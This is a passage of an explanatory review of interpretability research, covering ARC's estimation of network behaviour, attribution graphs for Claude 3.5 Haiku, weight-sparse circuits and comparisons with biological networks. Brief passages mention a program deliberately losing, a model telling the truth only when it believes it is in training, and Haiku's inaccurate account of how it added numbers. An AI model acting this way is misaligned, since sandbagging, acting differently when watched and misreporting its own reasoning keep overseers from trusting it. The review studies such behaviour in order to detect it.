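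A commenter there claims to have computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. The evidence is an AI-written summary of private code. It gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which matches the sampled figure to all six decimals. But the sampled figure has sampling error, and reducing it below the sixth decimal would take about 180 billion runs. It seems more likely that both numbers came from the same sample. The summary also omits the comparison of error with compute that the challenge requires for this network.

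### Proofs and estimates

Gross and colleagues apply a related standard in their compact proofs about the largest-of-four networks. A proof can be graded by its length and by how close its guaranteed accuracy comes to the network's true accuracy. A better understanding of the mechanism allows a shorter proof with a similar guarantee, or a tighter guarantee from a proof of similar length.

A proof has to allow for the worst case, whereas a mechanistic estimate can assume that unexplained terms are independent. Suppose an account leaves 100 small terms unexplained, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof must allow for a total of 1, but if the signs are independent, the total will typically be about 0.1.

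The estimate can be badly wrong if the signs are not independent, and training might have aligned them. ARC answers that such an alignment would have a reason, which one could then add to the explanation. This is an unproven conjecture about all computations.

### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from ARC that outperforms sampling on untrained networks. The networks are stacks of fully connected layers with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate the average value of each output.

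Average activity is easy to calculate in the first layer. A neuron with weight vector w receives a bell-curve input with standard deviation |w|, so its average activity after ReLU is |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4|w|. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these activities. In a wide network, the distribution of this sum is close to a bell curve but not exactly one.

The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the deviation with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. All higher orders are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The researchers choose a maximum order K and calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The weights transform cumulants in a simple way, and a polynomial approximates the non-linear function. The method predicts internal activity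 as well as output, because it calculates the average activity of every neuron.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and for errors below a certain size. They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

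They do much worse on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. With K = 3, going from four hidden layers to 32 at the same width would make the relative error 512 times larger.

A public contest exposed this weakness. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method, including sampling. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries, describes a team that cut the error of cumulant propagation by 77%. The improved method still had about eight times the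 squared error of a rival entry that ran the network on evenly spread inputs. Another entry used cumulants in the early layers to correct a sampled average, which reduced its error by about 18%.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, to give cumulant methods a better chance. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling altogether, but the first phase produced no evidence of this for deep networks.

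### Estimating rare failures

A sample of N inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N. Cumulants describe the whole distribution of an output, including its tails, so they can be used to estimate the probability of an event that never appears in the sample. ARC reports that, with about as much arithmetic as N samples need, the method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, that is a probability of 1 in 100 million. Before turning to random networks, ARC had studied rare outputs using other methods that rely on a model's internals. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, these also beat naive sampling.

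The purpose is to change how developers train models. Ordinary training corrects only the failures that appear in the training examples, so it may never correct a disastrous one that is very rare. If developers can estimate how the probability of that failure depends on each weight, they could train the network to reduce the probability directly. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training one network to imitate another by minimising an estimated loss. It worked, but not better than ordinary training.

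The method does not yet extend to trained networks. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low orders would miss them. ARC's plan works much like a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and an explanation that is updated at every training step to record the structure that the step adds.

Another reason to study training as well as the finished weights is theoretical. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, researchers could not find it by analysing the weights, but they might find it by studying a record of how it formed.

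How to represent the structure that training adds is still an open question. ARC says in its June 2026 post that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### Objections and replies

An explanation in ARC's sense may be unreadable. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what one would look like for a chess program, and whether it would contain the rules of chess. Christiano replied that it would not let anyone explain the rules to a person. It should let someone calculate how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games, and find positions that violate the assumptions its play depends on. If the program sometimes stopped trying to win, the estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, though no output would contain the word "trying".

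ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". A person can use the explanation only to answer questions they already knew to ask. Someone who never thought to ask about the chance of deliberate losses would learn nothing about them from it.

A second objection is that average accuracy is only one thing to predict. Two networks can both be right 95.3% of the time and fail on different sequences. ARC's requirement about contexts partly answers this. If the context is the first three numbers of a sequence, for example, the algorithm has to estimate accuracy separately for each opening. But ARC requires small errors only on average over random contexts and excludes questions chosen to defeat the algorithm, so an estimate could pass that test and still be wrong about a rare situation that matters. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sets the more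 demanding goal of predicting how a model will behave when its inputs change. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

The AlgZoo networks also have an advantage over language models because their inputs follow a known formula. Nobody can deduce from a language model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC would allow researchers to learn the input distribution by sampling, because training has shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to people. They would then deduce the model's behaviour on that distribution. According to the June post, ARC has spent very little time working concretely on this problem.

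Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so a search similar to training could produce both. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

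## Circuits in language models: attribution graphs and sparse weights

Nobody has fully explained a network of 432 parameters, so a complete account of a language model is far off. Researchers have instead explained single answers or simple tasks. The circuit for one such task, indirect object identification (IOI), consists of whole attention heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Two newer methods use much smaller parts. Anthropic approximates the MLP layers of an already trained model with features that people can interpret. OpenAI trains models in which nearly all the weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

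### Features in place of the MLP layers

The usual explanation for why single neurons often lack one clear role is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers with a much larger number of features, few of which are active at once. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer have the activities

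a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where E_ℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can add to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k D_kℓ a_k

where the D matrices hold learned weights and the sum runs over all layers k up to ℓ. Training rewards estimates that are close to the real MLP outputs and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

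Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This tests outputs on familiar inputs, the first of the six kinds of prediction. The test is fairly hard because the researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, since each layer takes the output of earlier layers as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported a figure of about 50% in November 2026.

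To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy, the "local replacement model":

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. At each layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's estimate from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed error term.
3. They fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.

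The copy matches the original's activity and output exactly, but only because the error terms add back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the whole MLP output.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effects of features add up. A head's attention weights normally depend on the same residual-stream vectors that carry the features. Once the weights are fixed, doubling a feature's activity doubles its direct effect on any later feature. The input to a feature t is then a simple sum over earlier features s:

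input(t) = Σ_s a_s w_st

Here w_st adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Tokens and error terms enter the sum in the same way. An attribution graph shows each term as an arrow from s to t. The graph therefore shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers keep only the parts that most influence the answer, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

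Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness test for circuits) is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. If a fifth of every node's input were error, a chain of two steps would have a completeness score of 0.8 but a replacement score of 0.64. One graph that Ameisen and colleagues published has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for these methods, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

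### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. In the attribution graph, two main paths lead to this answer. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activating a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

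The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. The model needs such a step because a feature's input is an amount from the first number plus an amount from the second. Suppose a single feature were active whenever the sum was 5, including for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum other than 5.

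The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features in Haiku itself. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The account therefore predicted which path an intervention would affect, but did not reliably predict the model's answer.

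Addition is also unusually easy to check, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on text examples. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for the pair 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features about subjects like refusals, for which no such plot exists.

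A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can't replace tracing the computation, because the two may differ. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, its explanation described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

### Testing the arrows

An attribution graph makes the third kind of prediction: how changing any feature will affect every later feature. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the model.

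Some of this agreement is automatic. The researchers kept attention fixed during the interventions and clamped the MLP outputs in the layers where they intervened. Under these conditions the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights, so only predictions of indirect effects can be wrong. They also often had to push features well beyond their normal range, and in the case studies they usually chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

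A broader check compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict an intervention's effects better a few layers away than many layers away.

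Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. In their clearest case, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and rhymed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits in other language models. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model did not always plan.

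### Prompts without a usable graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Attention causes many of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which a head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, not to any knowledge about 1945.

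Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer sometimes depends on one feature keeping another off.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention patterns to the graphs. An attention score comes from multiplying the vectors at two positions. Each vector is a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for each pairing of a feature at one position with a feature at the other. A term could show, for example, that an "Aunt" feature at the current position matches a "preceded by Aunt" feature at the earlier one. The difficulty is the number of terms,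 since with 235 active features at each position, a single score could have about 55,000.

The transcoder may also leave out steps. Suppose one layer of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A single transcoder feature for "Dallas" can write "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the second's. Both outputs are still right, and the penalty on active features favours this solution because it uses one feature instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of error in a toy model whose mechanism was known. The transcoders turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour.

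Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the middle of the computation can distinguish the two mechanisms. A model that takes both steps will then output "Sacramento", while one that uses the shortcut will still output "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement in Haiku and got "Sacramento", so the model does use the intermediate step. Their graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could be a real shortcut in the model or an artefact of the transcoder.

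### From one prompt to another

An attribution graph for one prompt cannot predict the model's answer to a new prompt, because the graph's error terms and attention patterns come from a recorded run. The researchers would first have to run the model on the new prompt, so the graph also cannot provide the sixth kind of prediction, an answer obtained with less computation than running the system.

Individual features do carry over to other kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for the pair 6 and 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model answered 1998. The role they had inferred from "36+59" thus correctly predicted the effect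 of an intervention on a very different kind of text.

Whole graphs generalize less well across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Large transcoders tend to split a general concept into many narrow features, so a feature in one prompt's graph may be missing from another's even when the model does much the same thing on both.

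One could instead describe the connections between features for all prompts at once. Part of each connection is the same on every prompt, and one can calculate it from the transcoder's weights. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including many pairs that are never active together. A significant proportion of the largest positive connections joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features involved in addition, the connections made sense, with features for pairs of digits leading to features for the right sums.

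### Neurons as an alternative

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than the model's own neurons on every measure they used. Two papers from 2026 support using neurons instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used a different method to score each neuron's effect on the answer. For subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was nearly perfectly faithful. The same approach found neurons for the step from Dallas to Texas. Neurons need no error terms because they are parts of the model itself.

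In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models they studied, these copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activity. Most of the other features depended on the transcoder's random starting weights. When they trained two transcoders on the same layer of a Gemma model, features with a close match in the other transcoder made up only 30% of the activity. Some nodes in an attribution graph may therefore reflect how the transcoder was trained rather than how the model works.

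They also built replacement models that kept only the most active neurons at each token and passed the result through one trained correction. These models predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, although they reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were still better at picking out very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

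### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret, rather than only analyzing a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

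The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) when every other node is fixed at its average activity over the training text. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream.

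One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. In Python, a string that opens with a double mark must end with a double mark, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention head, the detector supplies the key, so the last token attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
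3. The other neuron supplies the value, so the head copies a positive or negative number to the last token. The sign determines which mark the model outputs.

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit explains why the head attends where it does. Gao and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues with progress on attention in ordinary models, but note that the attention circuits they found are rarely simple, because several heads each do part of the computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the nine connections can perform the task on their own and that the model fails without them.

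### A circuit that predicted failures

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict when the model would fail. In this task the model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit gives every opening bracket the same positive value, averages this value over all the tokens so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the value is 1 and the cut-off is 0.15:

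| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested (wrong) |

The full model, with nothing ablated, made both errors. It failed on long nested lists and on flat lists preceded by a comment containing a stray bracket. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results cover the fourth and fifth kinds of prediction, new inputs and failures. The IOI circuit also predicted that a new kind of sentence would cause errors, but it could not explain why the model was still usually right. Here the size of the average explains when the model fails as the list gets longer.

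### Circuit size, cost and what remains unexplained

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. A model of a given size predicts text less well when more of its weights are zero. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes it more capable and its circuits simpler. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

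Most of what these models do is still unexplained. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks that looked simple. Even the description of the bracket circuit is incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. Some nodes also do other jobs on other text.

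*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's non-zero weights, far more than in a dense model, have explanations that hold across all the text the model receives, rather than only on a single task. Explaining weights one at a time does not yet account for the whole model's behaviour, but it avoids the problem of circuits that hold only for the prompts used to find them.

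### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But the search could also find circuits for things the model does not do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the corresponding real task of choosing "she" or "he".

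Drori found a worse problem on a simplified version of IOI, where the right continuation of a sentence like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" is "him". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people were of opposite gender. On these, a circuit can either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found a circuit that followed only the second rule and failed completely on same-gender sentences.

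Some nodes also functioned differently once the rest of the model was removed. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. It is also weaker against the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues tested predictions based on that circuit in the full model.

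The search can go wrong in this way because the effects of removing different parts can cancel, as they do for a head and a negative head. A circuit that leaves out both looks sufficient, although removing just one would change the score. In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposing weights reported similar problems and suspected that they also affect the recent neuron circuits. The researcher proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to remove.

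### Decomposing the weights of an ordinary model

Sparse training produces a new model, so it does not explain one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

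Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work directly on the weights of an ordinary model. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes to one direction in its output, u_c. The pieces and a remainder term add up to the original weights. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter on any given input, and the others can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To enforce this, an adversary searches during training for the combination of removals that does the most harm. If two pieces cancel each other, it would remove one and leave the other, which would change the output. A similar search exposed the gaps in the IOI circuit, but only after the circuit was finished.

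They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, its pieces gave a better trade-off between using few parts and reproducing the model's output, and were about as easy to interpret. The method covers attention layers the same way as MLP layers, because both consist of weight matrices. Many of the attention pieces span several heads. In one case, a query piece that responds to forms of "to be" combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Attribution graphs take such attention patterns as given.

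The decomposition's predictions are mainly about interventions. The adversarial ablations test whether supposedly unused pieces are unused. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the weights by hand. They rewrote part of the procedure the model uses to predict emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they had expected. This kind of edit is harder with transcoders, because their features do not correspond to particular weights in the model.

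## Wiring and dynamics: why the two biological models fared differently, and what carries over to transformers

The sea urchin program and the worm simulation both tried to calculate the activity of a network's parts from a description of the network. The sea urchin program was correct for 130 of 132 combinations of gene and region. The worm simulation predicted signals less accurately than a single average value would have. Neither group designed its study for comparison with the other, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from separate results.

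### Perturbation data and anatomy

| | Sea urchin gene network | Worm connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the links | Blocking genes and measuring the effect | Electron microscope images |
| What a link specifies | Direction, sign and how it combines with other links | Which cells connect, and by how many synapses |
| Activity of the parts | On or off | Graded |
| Timing | About three hours for nearly every link | Missing from the map |
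| Starting state | Known factors in the egg | An internal state that varies |

The most important difference is probably where the links come from. *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning* notes that experimental evidence supports every link in the sea urchin network. A connectome includes a link wherever two cells form a synapse, even if the synapse does nothing. The Transmitter reports that mice appear to have many silent synapses. A modeller who starts from anatomy therefore also has to guess which links matter.

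Treating genes as switches also makes the sea urchin model more tolerant of errors. Suppose a signal passes through three links and a modeller overestimates the strength of each by 30%. In a graded network, the predicted signal is too large by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. If the three parts are switches that come on at half strength, a slightly overestimated signal turns on the same switches as the true one, and the error disappears. *Neural Interactome* reports that, in recordings, the worm's neurons vary smoothly in voltage and do not fire all-or-nothing spikes, so they don't act as switches. The sea urchin model's predictions are also easier to get right because they are scored only on whether a gene is on or off, not on how active it is.

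A single delay was enough for the embryo, but signals in the worm act on several timescales. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), Kinger, Bertram and colleagues explain how this misleads anyone who compares only consecutive measurements. Suppose a neuron's activity follows

x(t + 1) = a₁ x(t) + a₂ x(t − 1) + noise

with a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0.5. The best prediction from x(t) alone multiplies it by 0.4, twice the true one-step influence, because x(t) also carries information about x(t − 1). Kinger and colleagues avoid this by including all the intermediate measurements. They applied their method to recordings from 21 worms and report better agreement with independently mapped connectomes.

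The rules for the worm's neurons may also change during an experiment. Atanas and colleagues found neurons that represent different behaviour in different states, and *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* describes shifts in the connectivity of interneurons without obvious changes in their activity. A rule for a worm's neuron has to hold whether the animal is feeding, fleeing or searching. A rule for one of the embryo's genes has to hold only in the single sequence of states that the embryo passes through once, at a controlled temperature.

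### Testing the explanation against the fitted worm model

If the worm simulation failed because it lacked the signs and strengths of connections, supplying them should fix it without changing the wiring. Creamer and colleagues did roughly this, and their fitted model predicted responses in new animals well. The Transmitter reports that a version without the connectome did poorly. So the connectome contained useful information, but predicting the responses also required perturbation data, the kind of data the sea urchin network was based on from the start.

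This result weakens the rest of the explanation. The fitted model has graded neurons and still works, so graded activity is an obstacle only when the connection strengths are guesses. Its strengths also stay the same whatever the worm is doing. Internal state may still matter, because the test used average responses, and averaging hides variation between states. Leifer told The Transmitter that a next step is to induce a state such as hunger and see how the signals change. A model with fixed strengths may do much worse on that test.

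Davidson's group wrote their rules from experiments on the same genes whose activity they then computed, whereas the successful worm model was tested on animals that had not been used to build it. The sea urchin program therefore did better than the first worm simulation partly because its test was easier.

Anatomy does better at predicting a circuit's function. In *Connectomes* (2026), a review of mostly fruit fly research, Kyllmann and Keesey describe visual neurons called Dm3. Researchers knew of two subtypes before the connectome revealed a third. They used the connections between the three subtypes and three other cell types to predict a circuit for seeing shapes and edges, and later recordings confirmed that function. Kyllmann and Keesey still call connectomes necessary but not sufficient.

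### Where a transformer differs from a worm

Most of the problems with the worm simulation cannot arise with a transformer. The weights give the exact sign and strength of every connection, and no signal bypasses the wiring as a neuropeptide does. Researchers can also return the network to the same state before each experiment, so they don't need to average over animals with different internal states.

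They can also run any perturbation they choose. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 sets of three. At 100 runs a second, a computer could ablate every one of these sets on one prompt in about 80 minutes. The worm experiment that Haspel and colleagues proposed would activate a given set of three neurons about once in 70 years. But the heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes, so nobody can run every perturbation.

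A transformer does lack the obvious choice of parts that biologists usually have, since genes and cells have boundaries before anyone builds a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, head, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read out the details of a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was selective for those details. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed the information in the others. Superposition creates a similar problem in transformers.

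### Attention changes the connections with every input

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity, and *A Path Already Walked*, a proposal to use their network methods in interpretability, applies the distinction to transformers. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, or the weights. Functional connectivity is correlated activity. Effective connectivity is the influence of one part on another, which researchers measure by intervening. (The worm atlas measures effective connectivity in this sense, although Randi and colleagues called the links functional.)

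In a transformer, effective connectivity can change completely from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed. For example, an input might mention a red cup at position 1 and a blue box at position 2, followed by one more word. An attention head scores each position by multiplying the last word's query by that position's key.

- Position 1 has key (1, 0) and value +1, for red.
- Position 2 has key (0, 1) and value −1, for blue.
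- The query is (4, 0) if the last word is "cup", (0, 4) if it is "box", and (0, 0) otherwise.

If the last word is "cup", the scores are 4 and 0, and softmax gives position 1 a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.98. For simplicity, the table leaves out the last position's attention to itself.

| Last word | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Output | Change after removing position 1's value |
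|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.96 (red) | 0.98 |
| "box" | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.96 (blue) | 0.02 |
| Another word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A researcher who ablated position 1 only on prompts ending in "box" would conclude that the position hardly matters. Averaging over the "cup" and "box" prompts would give an effect of 0.50, which is wrong for both. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* similarly criticises worm maps averaged over trials for describing the general function of a group of neurons but not how it changes behaviour from one moment to the next.

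The transformer's weights, however, also contain the rule for changing the connections. In the example, the keys and queries determine when the head attends to position 1, and anyone can calculate them. An account that includes this rule can predict the routing on a new prompt. Attribution graphs usually leave the rule out because they take the attention patterns from a recorded run.

A model may also use different parts for different prompts on the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that existing methods can merge several mechanisms into one circuit when the prompts in a dataset rely on different mechanisms. The researchers instead score how much each connection matters on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and look for a circuit in each group. The groups are only hypotheses about different mechanisms, so the researchers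 test them by comparing how faithful the circuits are on each group.

Normalisation also makes a component's effect depend on the input. A typical transformer divides the stream by its size before each attention or MLP layer, which is the same kind of division that contributes to self-repair. Suppose one component contributes 3 to the stream and everything else contributes 4 at right angles to it. The total size is 5, so the component's share after normalisation is 0.6. If the rest doubles to 8, the share falls to about 0.35, although the component's output has not changed. Its effect therefore cannot be determined from its own weights and activity alone.

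### Layers as time steps

Neuroscientists often describe a population of neurons by the path its activity follows over time. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, proposed studying the residual stream in the same way, with layers in place of moments. If h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, then

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where f_ℓ is whatever the layer adds. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), the same two researchers calculated the derivative of this step at every layer of three language models, using 1,000 passages of text. The derivative is a matrix that shows how a small disturbance changes as it crosses one layer. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers shows what happens to it by the end.

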